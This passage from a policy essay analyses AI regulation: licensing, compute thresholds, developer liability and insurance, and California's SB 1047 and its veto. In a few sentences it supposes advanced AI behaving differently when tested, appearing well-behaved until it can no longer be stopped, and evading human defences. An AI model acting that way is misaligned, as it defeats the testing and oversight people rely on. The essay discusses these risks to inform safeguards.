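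The requirements might also push companies into safety research, as Russell hoped, but that depends on how the companies comply. A company could filter certain topics out of its chatbot's answers without understanding the model any better. Russell described the safety training of 2023 as "highly porous", and a company could pass a fixed list of tests with such methods if the regulator tolerated occasional failures.

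Bengio and colleagues put the burden of proof on the developer. Each company would have to argue that its own plans keep the risk within limits set by the government, so the law would not need to define a safe system in general. They added that the argument would be easier to make for less capable models. If a model were bad at biology and hacking, for example, the company could argue that it was unable to cause a catastrophe in those ways.

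That argument fails once a model becomes good at them. The company must then show that the model will not misuse its abilities and that other people cannot misuse them. Bengio and colleagues warned in the same paper that tests can reveal a dangerous ability but cannot reliably rule one out, and that an advanced system might behave differently during a test. A regulator who accepted this would have to refuse every application above some level of capability until researchers found better methods, which would make licensing a conditional prohibition. A more lenient regulator would grant licences on evidence that the scientists consider inadequate.

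Russell's requirements are therefore a reasonable way to address harms that testers can specify, such as advice on making weapons. They are not enough to prevent loss of control unless the regulator also treats missing evidence as a reason to refuse a license.

### Why compute thresholds age

A given amount of compute can train a more dangerous model as algorithms improve. Bengio and colleagues estimated that training algorithms were becoming 2.5 times more efficient each year and that chips were becoming 1.4 times more cost-effective. If both trends continued, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP by using 4 × 10^25 FLOP a year later and about 6 × 10^24 after three years. The cost would fall by a factor of 3.5 each year, so matching a $100 million training run would cost about $2.3 million after three years.

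Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, used the same trend to argue in 2023 that licensing would fail. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they noted that the cost of training an image classifier to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. They put the cost of training Falcon, then one of the most capable open-source language models, at less than $1 million, but the hourly prices they quoted give a total of about $0.8 million to $2.3 million, although large customers pay less.

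Malicious developers would not apply for a licence, so governments would have to find them by watching data centres. As training became cheaper, this surveillance would have to cover more and more computers. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that a compute threshold could gain a few years at most.

A fixed compute threshold becomes less accurate over time. Better algorithms let developers build dangerous models with less compute than the threshold, while cheaper chips bring more ordinary companies above it. The regulator can lower the threshold to include the dangerous models, but then even more models that are harmless will need a licence. Anderljung and colleagues wanted regulators to consider data quality and algorithms as well, and to refine the definition as they learned which training runs produce dangerous abilities. This would improve accuracy, but companies would find it harder to know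 in advance whether the law applied to them.

Developers can also improve a model after training by fine-tuning it, connecting it to other software or letting it compute for longer before it answers. Two models trained with the same amount of compute may therefore differ greatly in what they can do. A compute threshold is still useful for deciding which models to examine, as long as the regulator does not assume that models below it are safe.

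### Do licences protect incumbents?

Narayanan and Kapoor also objected that licences would help the companies that already lead the industry. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had asked Congress for an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", according to Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*. Narayanan and Kapoor saw the industry's lobbying for licences as regulatory capture, in which companies gain influence over the rules meant to restrain them.

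They argued that concentration could also make AI less safe. If thousands of applications use the same model, one security flaw affects them all. If every employer screens candidates with that model, the same person may be rejected everywhere.

Anderljung and colleagues accepted that regulation can strengthen incumbents, and suggested subsidies to help smaller organizations comply. Bengio and colleagues wanted to spare academic research and small, predictable models, and to concentrate regulation on the few systems trained on billion-dollar supercomputers. A company that can afford such a computer can afford to apply for a licence. Delay is a more serious concern, because a rival can keep selling its approved model while a newcomer waits for a decision.

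This objection is in some tension with the claim that nobody could enforce licensing, because licences would not reduce competition much if developers could easily evade the rules. Both can be true only if legitimate companies obey and malicious developers do not. That is plausible, but licences would then still control most commercial development.

The behaviour of leading companies is mixed evidence. In 2026 Anthropic circulated a draft bill without a licence requirement. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, only a federal judge could halt a model, and only for an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. So at least one incumbent prefers a weaker rule to the protection a licence might offer. But Anthropic was also trying to write the law that would govern it.

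### Who could judge a safety case?

Bengio and colleagues wanted to make developers produce the evidence of safety, partly because they doubted that governments could quickly acquire the expertise to test advanced models themselves. This only partly solves the problem, since officials who cannot test a model may not notice what a well-written safety case leaves out. Anderljung and colleagues recommended public investment in expertise, independent advice and a waiting period before former regulators may work for the companies they supervised.

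Stanford HAI favoured incident reports and outside audits under government oversight, because these would let officials verify companies' claims without drastically expanding their own capacity. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House in July 2026, takes a similar approach. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the government would license the organizations that assess AI companies. The commerce secretary could suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Under the bill, a company could continue development unless the government intervened, whereas a developer licence would require the government's approval first.

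### Narayanan and Kapoor's case in 2026

In May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor restated their position in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They now put more weight on the growth of government power. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts before anyone has demonstrated harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal democratic process. Licensing does the first two, but it would not bypass the democratic process if Congress passed it as an ordinary law.

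Narayanan and Kapoor had also cut their estimate of how long restrictions could keep dangerous abilities scarce, from a few years to a few months, because open-weight models and publicly available commercial ones follow so closely behind the frontier. To keep those abilities scarce for longer, a government would have to control open-weight releases and perhaps approve every new model. Narayanan and Kapoor asked supporters of such rules where they would stop, and pointed to the US government's earlier attempts to restrict encryption software. Courts and later administrations undid those restrictions, which could have held back a technology that online banking now depends on.

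Narayanan and Kapoor would rather invest in resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. Companies that sell synthetic DNA could screen orders more carefully, and hospitals and power grids could use AI to find their own security flaws. These measures work no matter who built the model an attacker uses. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that governments have done little of this so far, and that voluntary evaluations before release could give defenders time to prepare.

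This argument is strong for misuse, the risk their essay addresses, but weaker for loss of control. Bengio and colleagues also wanted to strengthen society's defences, but they expected AI systems eventually to become capable enough to get around any that people build. They wanted to stop developers from creating such a system without evidence that it would be safe. How cheaply others can copy last year's models matters less for that purpose. The most advanced training runs remain expensive and relatively easy to find. But if competitors are only months behind, refusing one company a licence will not delay a dangerous system for long unless other countries refuse as well. National licensing would therefore need something like the international treaty that Bengio proposed to the senators.

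## What would legal liability add?

Liability, unlike licensing, leaves developers to decide how careful to be. Companies usually know more about their systems than officials do, so the prospect of paying for harm could lead them to fix dangers that no regulator has thought of. How well this works depends on the legal standard and how much the company can pay.

### What the scientists have asked for

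Under a negligence standard, a developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care and this failure caused the harm, so it owes nothing if it spends enough on safety. Strict liability requires no fault, so safety spending reduces what the developer owes only by making accidents rarer or smaller. Either standard can be combined with compulsory insurance, which replaces the risk of a huge bill with a regular premium. The premium may fall if the insurer can see that the system has become safer.

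Bengio has mostly described a form of liability close to negligence. He told Live Science, in *Humanity faces a 'catastrophic' future if we don’t regulate AI*, that companies should have safety plans and disclose their test results, and that "they could be sued" if they did not follow the state of the art in protecting the public. According to Research Money's *AI development is like speeding in a car*, after the veto of SB 1047 he named transparency and liability as the two things governments could use to change the AI race.

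Hinton and Russell supported a similar standard in the *Science* article they wrote with Bengio and others. They wanted frontier developers and owners to be accountable for harms that they could reasonably foresee and prevent, including harms that foreseeably arise from deploying a powerful system whose behaviour nobody can predict. A company could therefore not excuse itself by saying that it had not expected its model's behaviour. The scientists also wanted governments to hold developers liable if their safety claims turned out to be false, which would discourage exaggeration in a safety case.

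In early November 2025, Bengio wrote on social media that liability insurance for AI developers could be an "excellent market-based incentive" and was "an option worth considering". He linked to a Financial Times piece with a stronger headline, "Force AI firms to buy nuclear-style insurance". Liability has not been his first demand; he did not mention it in his December 2023 statement to the Senate.

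### The judgment-proof problem

Suppose an AI system has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm, an expected harm of $1 billion a year. A safeguard that halved the risk would prevent $500 million of expected harm a year and cost $200 million a year, so someone should buy it.

But suppose the developer can pay at most $50 billion. Its expected liability is then $50 million a year, and the safeguard would reduce this by $25 million. A company that considers only its own costs will not spend $200 million on the safeguard to save $25 million.

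Shavell (1986) analysed this situation in general in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. An injurer is judgment-proof if it cannot fully pay what it owes. Shavell's example was an electric utility with $100 million in assets considering whether to build a nuclear plant, which could cause billions of dollars in losses. The utility may spend too little on safety, and it may build the plant even if it is not worth the risk.

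Let *x* be the cost of care, *p*(*x*) the probability of an accident at that level of care, *h* the harm and *y* the injurer's assets. Society is best off when *x* + *p*(*x*)*h* is as small as possible. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005), the injurer instead minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*)min(*y*, *h*), so any harm beyond its assets does not affect its decision.

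Shavell also found that negligence can work better than strict liability when assets are limited. Under strict liability, the developer in the example would need at least $400 billion at stake before halving the risk was worth $200 million a year. Under negligence, $200 billion would be enough if courts regarded the safeguard as reasonable care, because buying it would then remove the developer's entire expected liability. Shavell assumed that care takes effort rather than money. When care costs money, strict liability can sometimes produce more of it, according to MacMinn's *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (2002).

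The table shows the developer's expected yearly costs under different rules, including the price of the safeguard, assuming that insurance premiums equal the expected harm.

| Rule | Without safeguard | With safeguard | Does the developer buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, developer can pay everything | $1 billion | $700 million | Yes |
| Strict liability, developer can pay $50 billion | $50 million | $225 million | No |
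| Negligence, developer can pay $50 billion | $50 million | $200 million | No |
| Full compulsory insurance, insurer can check the safeguard | $1 billion | $700 million | Yes |
| Full compulsory insurance, insurer cannot check it | $1 billion | $1.2 billion | No |

The assumed $50 billion limit may be too low for the largest companies. Common Dreams cited a valuation of nearly $2 trillion for Anthropic's planned share offering. Owners who could lose that much would have a reason to buy the safeguard, even if most of the value disappeared in the disaster before victims could claim it. The problem is worse for smaller developers and for disasters that cost far more than $1 trillion.

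### Can insurance repair it?

Compulsory insurance works in the example only if the insurer can tell whether the developer has the safeguard. Otherwise the premium is the same either way, and the developer saves nothing by being careful. Shavell warned that compulsory insurance could even reduce care in this case, because the company would no longer be risking its own assets. He noted that an insurer can easily check whether a plant has installed a safety device, but may not be able to tell how well the plant trains its operators.

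AI insurers would have a similar difficulty. They could check how a developer protects its weights from theft, but if Bengio and Russell are right, nobody can yet verify that a highly capable model is aligned. Insurance would therefore do more to improve ordinary security than to reduce the risk of misalignment, which worries the scientists most.

Supporters of AI insurance cite fire insurance as a precedent. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, recounts how Benjamin Franklin founded a mutual insurer in Philadelphia in 1752 that encouraged people to build in brick. A blog post by LawAI, a legal research institute, explains why an insurer might invest more in safety than its customers do. A fireproof house also protects the houses next door, and although its owner doesn't benefit from that added protection, a company that insures the whole street does.

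Fires were common enough for insurers to learn from them, but there is no such record of AI catastrophes. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) describes insurers drafting standard clauses that exclude AI. The think tank wants a federal database of AI incidents because insurers lack data on how often losses occur and how large they are. The database would help insurers price frequent, moderate losses, but they could learn little from small incidents about the probability of a $1 trillion loss.

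The nuclear industry offers another model. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operator of a large US reactor must buy private insurance, now about $500 million per site. If an accident costs more, the operators of all such reactors contribute up to a fixed amount per reactor, no matter whose plant failed. The insurance and contributions together provide roughly $16 billion. The operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress would have to decide on any further compensation.

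Operators who may have to pay for each other's accidents have a reason to watch each other. But a pool of AI developers would be much smaller. If five companies each contributed $50 billion, they would cover a quarter of the harm in the example. The liability cap is also a weakness, since operators don't have to pay for harm above it. Congress adopted it to attract private investment in nuclear power, not to make reactors safer.

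Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, nevertheless considers the nuclear precedent successful. He would make frontier developers strictly and exclusively liable, up to a limit, for events that caused or easily could have caused catastrophic losses, and would require them to carry insurance. Exclusive liability means that victims could claim only from the developer, so they would not have to argue over whether the developer or its customer was responsible. CSIS suggests a federal backstop for losses that private insurers cannot absorb, and *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, a law review article, also takes Price-Anderson as its model. Public money would help victims but would not give developers more reason to prevent the harm.

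Other proposals collect the money in advance:

- Trout (2024) proposes in another paper that developers above a compute threshold pay the government a fee for each training run. The fee would depend on effective compute, which takes account of better algorithms as well as hardware. It would discourage very large runs, but unless the government also gave discounts for safeguards, developers would have no new reason to buy them.
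- AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds, perhaps as a condition of a licence. Investors would put up money that a separate legal entity holds as collateral, and the developer would pay them regularly for taking the risk. If a defined catastrophe occurred, the investors would lose some or all of their money and victims could receive it. The cover could be no larger than the sum investors were willing to lose.
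- Frontier companies could insure each other through a mutual, as Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, recommend. The mutual would enforce standards, review incidents and pay for safety research. Its members would have the expertise that outside insurers lack, but they might also agree to be lenient with one another.

### Punitive damages for near misses

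The law professor Gabriel Weil would let courts add punitive damages when an AI system causes a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe. These damages would reflect the larger risk, because the developer might be unable to pay for the harm if the catastrophe happened.

Suppose the system in the example also has a 5% chance each year of causing a smaller accident that costs $100 million, and that the same safeguard would halve that risk too. The developer already expects to pay $50 million of the $1 billion in expected catastrophic harm. To make the developer bear the remaining $950 million, a court would add $19 billion to the damages for each small accident, because 5% of $19 billion is $950 million. The developer would then buy the safeguard, because it would save the company about $500 million a year.

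The Hugging Face break-in might qualify. But a court would have to estimate how likely a similar failure was to cause a catastrophe, and there is no record from which to calculate this. The award in the example is also 190 times the compensation. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of much more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional, so Congress or the courts would probably have to change the law.

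Weil's approach also depends on small accidents that warn of larger ones. A misaligned system that behaved well until it could no longer be stopped might never cause a small accident, so its developer would have no punitive damages to fear.

### Why damages cannot deter extinction

Levine (2025) wrote in *AI Insurance Is Expensive*, "If AI wipes out humanity, there will be no humans left to sue." Raising the damages makes no difference if no court will award them. A private insurer has no reason to charge for extinction either, because it would never have to pay the claim. An AI company's managers would die too, which gives them a strong personal reason to be careful, but legal liability doesn't strengthen it.

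Punitive damages for near misses and fees on training runs avoid this problem because developers pay them before any catastrophe. But someone must first estimate the probability of extinction and decide how much to charge for that risk. Liability therefore depends on the same uncertain judgment as licensing, and a developer that can afford the charge may still go ahead.

Preventing loss of control, as Bengio, Hinton and Russell want to do, requires rules that apply before harm occurs. In *Science* they recommended liability together with evaluations and safety cases. Shavell's analysis also supports keeping liability when regulation exists. A company that only has to obey safety rules does not pay for the harm its systems still cause, so it may build too many risky systems. A regulator also can require only the precautions it knows about.

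Some opponents of regulation prefer liability alone. In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (2026), Gary Marcus criticized the investor Joe Lonsdale for treating liability as an argument against regulation. Marcus wants AI companies to pay for the damage they cause, but he thinks liability is pointless without suitable regulation. That claim is too strong for harms like defamation, where a victim can sue and the company can pay, but it is much closer to the truth for loss of control.

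### Proof, research and open weights

Even under strict liability, the victim must prove that the defendant caused the harm. If a terrorist used a chatbot, several textbooks and an expert's advice to make a pathogen, a court would have to decide whether the attack would have happened without the chatbot. The best evidence might be in the chatbot company's records. Trout, Kvist and Dattani add that courts are slow and that most cases end in settlements drafted by lawyers, so experts never investigate what went wrong.

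Critics also fear that liability will discourage useful research. Shavell's 2005 paper supports part of this objection by showing that compulsory insurance can keep people from doing work that is worth more than the harm it risks, because they cannot afford the premium. A university group with a small model should pay very little if the premium reflects its risk. But an insurer that cannot estimate the risk may charge too much or refuse to cover the group.

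Open-weight models raise the question of who should pay when a modified model causes harm. The person who removed its safeguards may be anonymous or have no money. If the original developer must pay for whatever anyone does with its model, it may stop publishing weights. The standard in *Science* falls between these extremes. A developer can foresee that users will remove safeguards but can't prevent it once the weights are public, so a court would have to decide whether publishing them was itself unreasonable. Publishing a small research model should usually count as reasonable, but publishing a model that could help someone start a pandemic might well not.

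### The bills in Congress and the EU's new rules

Americans harmed by AI can already sue. Section 230, the 1996 law that generally protects online platforms from liability for their users' posts, is widely thought not to cover text that a company's own AI generates. Schonander and MacCarthy noted in *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public* (2026) that courts were hearing defamation and wrongful death claims against AI companies and that one case had settled.

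Several federal bills would change the rules. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court for defects. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from some lawsuits if they disclosed enough about their models. A bill from Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would restrict training on personal data and copyrighted work, which has little to do with catastrophic risk. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026) objected that this bill would cripple AI developers. According to WLRN, the FRONTIER Act provides for civil and criminal penalties if a company defies an order to suspend development. Such penalties go to the government and do not compensate victims.

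In September 2026, Hawley called for making AI companies liable for whatever their bots do, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government would not be the companies' "liability shield" (Pringle 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). By late October, Congress had still not passed any of these bills, and Congress and the president were "far from consensus" on the government's role (Baird 2026, *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*).

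The EU has extended ordinary product liability to AI but has not adopted liability rules specific to AI. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to prove fault and causation, but in 2025 it withdrew the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective software, including AI, when it injures people or damages their property or data.

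Under the directive, victims must still show a defect and a causal link, but courts may presume either if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be true. Free and open-source software developed outside commercial activity is exempt. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control can become liable as its manufacturer, which partly settles who pays when an altered open-weight model causes harm. The directive does not require developers to insure, so a victim may win in court against a company that cannot pay.

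## What did California's SB 1047 require, and why did they back it?

California's SB 1047 would have required developers to meet safety duties before releasing a model and made them liable for harm afterwards. State senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. Both houses passed it that August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. Hinton, Bengio and Russell all supported the bill, although it did not include licensing and required much less of developers than Bengio and Russell had recommended to the US Senate a year earlier.

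### Models and harms

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the computing power cost more than $100 million at market prices. A fine-tuned version of a covered model was also covered if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The company that did the fine-tuning then had the same duties as an original developer, while a start-up that spent $1 million adapting someone else's model had none of these duties.

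From 2027, a state agency was to update the two compute thresholds every year. It could not change the dollar amounts, which would rise only with inflation.

The developer's main duty was to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", which could take four forms:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
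- harm on the same scale from an AI model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity

The bill did not count harm that came from information an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. It did not define "mass casualties", so a court might have had to decide how many deaths or injuries the term meant.

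Of the harms in the bill's definition, only harm from AI acting with little oversight clearly involves loss of control. The definition does not mention extinction, and most of the bill would make sense to someone who worried only about terrorists and hackers.

### One developer, from plan to release

Had the bill become law, a company planning the training run described earlier, with 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP at a cost of $150 million, could have started without anyone's permission. But if it rented a large computing cluster, the cluster's operator would have had to record the company's identity and means of payment, assess whether it intended to train a covered model, and be able to shut down its work.

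Before training, the company would have to secure the model against theft and misuse, including by attackers with great expertise and resources. It would also have to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", stopping the training and every copy of the model under its control. The Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig (2024), in *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill*, compared this to requiring circuit breakers in an electrical grid. The company had to describe when it would carry out a shutdown, but the bill did not require one at any particular time. The shutdown requirement did not cover copies controlled by others, so it would have done little about an open-weight model after release.

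Before training, the company would also have to write a safety and security protocol, the bill's central document. The protocol had to describe how the company would test for an unreasonable risk of critical harm, how the tests would account for later changes to the model, such as someone removing its safeguards, and when the company would shut the model down. It had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company was following it. The company would have to publish a copy, redacted to protect trade secrets and public safety, and the state's Attorney General could demand the full version. This was less than a safety case, because the company had to explain how it would manage the risk but didn't have to demonstrate that the risk was low.

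Once the model was trained, the company would have to assess whether it could cause critical harm, record its tests in enough detail for others to replicate them, and add appropriate safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, the company could not release the model and could use it internally only for training, evaluation or legal compliance. The bill therefore covered some of the period before release, which a deployment licence would miss.

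The company would be the first to judge whether the risk was unreasonable. It would have up to 30 days after first using or releasing the model to send the Attorney General a signed statement of compliance, so officials might not see its assessment until the public already had access. It would then have to submit a new statement every year and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor each year to check its compliance.

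The company would have to report to the Attorney General within 72 hours if, for example, the model's weights escaped or the model acted on its own in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face might well have qualified.

The company also could not stop employees from telling the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner that it was breaking the law, or punish them for it. Employees would have the same protection if they reasonably believed that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the model was too small for the bill's other rules and the company had broken no law. The company would also have to provide an anonymous internal channel for complaints.

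The Attorney General could sue for damages, punitive damages or a court order. If a violation injured someone, damaged property or created an imminent threat to public safety, the state could also seek a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the training compute, or 30% for a later violation. This company's fine would be at most $15 million for a first violation and $45 million for a later one. A court deciding whether the company had taken reasonable care could compare its protocol with those of its competitors. A company with weak precautions might therefore have defended itself by showing that its rivals' precautions were no better, though the comparison would not have settled the case.

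The bill let courts hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had arranged their corporate structure to avoid paying damages. But it did not require insurance, so a company could still have owed more in damages than it could pay.

### What the August amendments removed

Wiener made substantial changes to the bill in mid-August, shortly before the final votes. Nathan Calvin listed them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. The earlier version would have created a regulator called the Frontier Model Division. The amendments gave its most important tasks to an existing agency, under a nine-member Board of Frontier Models that had to approve the agency's regulations but did not approve AI models. They also removed the criminal penalty for perjury in developers' statements of compliance.

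Another change removed fines for violations, such as skipping safety tests, that caused no harm or imminent danger. Marcus, who still supported the bill, complained in *Why California’s AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law* that it could now be used only after something really bad had happened. This was somewhat overstated, because the state could still fine a developer over an imminent threat or ask a court to intervene before harm occurred.

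The amendments also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". If the scientists are right that no known method gives assurance about highly capable AI, a strict court might have found that no developer of such a system could meet the original standard. Under the new standard, a developer could comply by being as careful as a reasonable person in its position, even if much uncertainty remained. Calvin presented the change as a clarification, but it could have determined whether a company was allowed to release the most capable models.

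Developers no longer had to specify their tests before training, either. Calvin explained that testing is gradual and that a company may not know in advance which tests it will need. Other changes made the bill stricter or more open by requiring developers to publish their protocols and audit reports, and auditors to follow binding rules. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that some people thought the amendments weakened the bill but made it more likely to pass.

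### The letter of 7 August

A week before the amendments, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, urged Newsom and the leaders of both houses to support the bill. They called it the "bare minimum for effective regulation" and considered it remarkably light given the scale of the risks. They noted that it had no licensing regime, let companies assess their own risks and did not hold them strictly liable even for a catastrophe.

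Their first reason was that they expected people to misuse AI to attack infrastructure or develop weapons, and they thought the risks would grow as companies built agents that act without human direction. They admitted that the nature and timing of the risks were uncertain, but saw a real possibility that some would emerge within years.

Some investors had dismissed such scenarios as science fiction. The four professors replied that, if so, companies should not object to being held accountable for preventing them. A company that is sure no catastrophe will happen should expect to pay nothing for one, so this is a good answer to complaints about liability, but it is a weaker answer to complaints about audits and paperwork, which would cost money even if the danger were imaginary.

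They gave several reasons why the bill would not drive companies out of California:

- It applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, which few start-ups could afford.
- Large developers had already promised to take many of the same measures voluntarily.
- Europe and China had stricter rules, the professors wrote, though they did not set out a comparison.
- Any developer doing business in California would have to comply wherever it had its headquarters, so moving would not help unless it gave up the world's fifth-largest economy.
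- Basic safety checks would strengthen public confidence in AI, which the companies needed to succeed.

The point about headquarters is the strongest reply to the claim that companies would leave. The point about voluntary promises suggests that the bill would have burdened careful companies little, but also raises the question of what it would have added. The professors answered that companies had "massive incentives" not to keep such promises. They noted that governments and industry had made aircraft and medicines safe through deliberate effort, and cited Boeing as an example of the result when regulators let a company supervise itself. They added that the United States had fewer rules for potentially catastrophic AI than for sandwich shops.

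They particularly praised the bill's whistleblower protections, because employees at some leading companies had described development there as reckless. They would have preferred a federal law, but Congress was deadlocked. The Supreme Court had also just made it harder for federal agencies to fill the gap by ending Chevron deference, under which courts accepted agencies' reasonable interpretations of unclear laws.

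### The letters on the final bill

The professors wrote their August letter before the amendments, but a second letter shows that they accepted the weaker version. In *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics*, Russell, Yu, Hinton and colleagues (2024) asked Newsom to sign the bill that the legislature had passed. Bengio and Lessig also signed the letter. The signers disagreed about which risks were most serious but called the bill "a solid step forward".

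They argued that voluntary commitments put responsible companies at a disadvantage against less careful competitors. They also opposed limiting liability to businesses that build applications with a model. If a criminal uses a model to cause mass damage, there may be no such business to sue.

They made a more ambitious argument for liability. If the threat of having to pay changed a company's decision to release a model, they wrote, the company itself must believe that the risk of catastrophe was too high. That does not quite follow, because a company might also hold back a safe model for fear that a court would blame it unfairly or that a lawsuit would be expensive even if it won. Their summary of the bill was also a little too reassuring. It said developers would be liable for damages only after a critical harm, but the state could seek a fine if a violation injured a single person.

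In September, around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta released their own statement, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill*. Hinton, who had left Google the year before, also signed it. The signers warned that powerful models might soon give more people access to biological weapons and help them attack critical infrastructure. They also thought companies could feasibly test for such dangers and adopt reasonable safeguards.

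Their testimony was most useful on whether compulsory tests were feasible, because some opponents thought the science was too immature. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* reported that 37 of the signers worked at companies that opposed the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. They took some professional risk by signing, which makes their support more credible, but they were a small fraction of their companies' staff.

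### Why support a weaker rule?

The table compares the final bill with what Bengio and Russell asked of the Senate in 2023.

| Demand in 2023 | What SB 1047 contained |
|---|---|
| Licences for highly capable systems | None |
| Proof of safety before full training (Bengio) or release (Russell) | A written plan before training, then the developer's own assessment |
| Independent audits | Yes, every year from 2026 |
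| Reports of serious incidents | Yes, within 72 hours |
| A way to shut down every copy of a system | Only for copies that the developer controls |
| Removal of unsafe systems from the market | Only if a court orders it |
| A regulator that decides whether a company may publish a model's weights | No, the developer decides and may be liable |
| A new agency for AI | A board that approves an existing agency's regulations |

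The biggest difference is that Bengio and Russell had wanted developers to bear the burden of proof. SB 1047 banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, but the Attorney General would normally have had to prove in court that a company had broken this rule.

The scientists acknowledged that the bill was weak and backed it as a beginning. When Wiener introduced it, Bengio called it "a major step toward the requirements that I've recommended to legislators" (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*). On 15 August, replying in *Fortune* to Fei-Fei Li's criticism, Bengio (2024) again described it as a bare minimum and a first step. Hinton had said in February that he wanted "legislation with real teeth". The amendments weakened the bill, but he continued to support it.

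Lessig explained the reasoning in most detail. He described SB 1047 as a "protocol bill", which required companies to adopt safety procedures without specifying them. Leading companies said they already had such procedures, but auditors and whistleblowers would make it harder for them to ignore their own rules. He also considered the bill a backstop in case Donald Trump won the election and revoked the Biden administration's modest protections, which Trump later did.

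This is a sensible political argument. With Congress unlikely to act, the realistic alternative to SB 1047 in 2024 was to rely on voluntary promises, and audits and incident reports could have given legislators better evidence for stricter rules later. However, SB 1047 might not have prevented loss of control, because a developer could follow the best protocol in the industry and still fail to align its system.

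### The votes and the veto

The state Senate first passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May 2024, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). The Assembly passed the amended version by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate approved it by 30 to 9 the next day, according to the Wikipedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Opposition in the Senate had grown even though the bill had become milder. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

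Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his message to the Senate, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that it regulated models by their size and cost instead of their risk. He warned that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". It would also apply strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, even if nobody used the model in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data.

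His point about smaller models has some merit. At the rates of progress that Bengio and colleagues estimated in *Science*, another developer could match the imaginary company's $150 million model for about $43 million a year later. The bill would not cover that model, and the state agency could not have included it by lowering the compute threshold, because the agency could not change the $100 million minimum. But this is a reason to extend the bill to dangerous smaller models rather than to leave the largest ones without rules.

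His point about basic functions is weaker. A general-purpose model that drafts letters for one user may help another plan a cyberattack, and its developer cannot know how people will use it. A law that covered only intended uses would not address the misuse that the bill was meant to prevent.

Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting and that a state law might be justified if Congress did nothing. He wanted such a law to rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. He did not say how much evidence would be enough, which is hard to specify for harms that have not happened yet.

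Wiener replied the same day that companies building extremely powerful technology now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". In a statement from his office, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, he complained that Newsom had criticised the bill for going too far and for not going far enough, and had not raised his concerns while there was still time to change it. He called it absurd to say the bill lacked an empirical basis, since leading AI researchers had helped to write it. Their involvement is a reason to take the bill seriously, but it does not answer the objection about smaller models. Calvin called the veto an unnecessary gamble with public safety, and Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, another sponsor, blamed the technology industry's influence.

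Wiener also promised to work with Newsom's advisers on new legislation. Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed another of Wiener's AI bills, SB 53 (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025).

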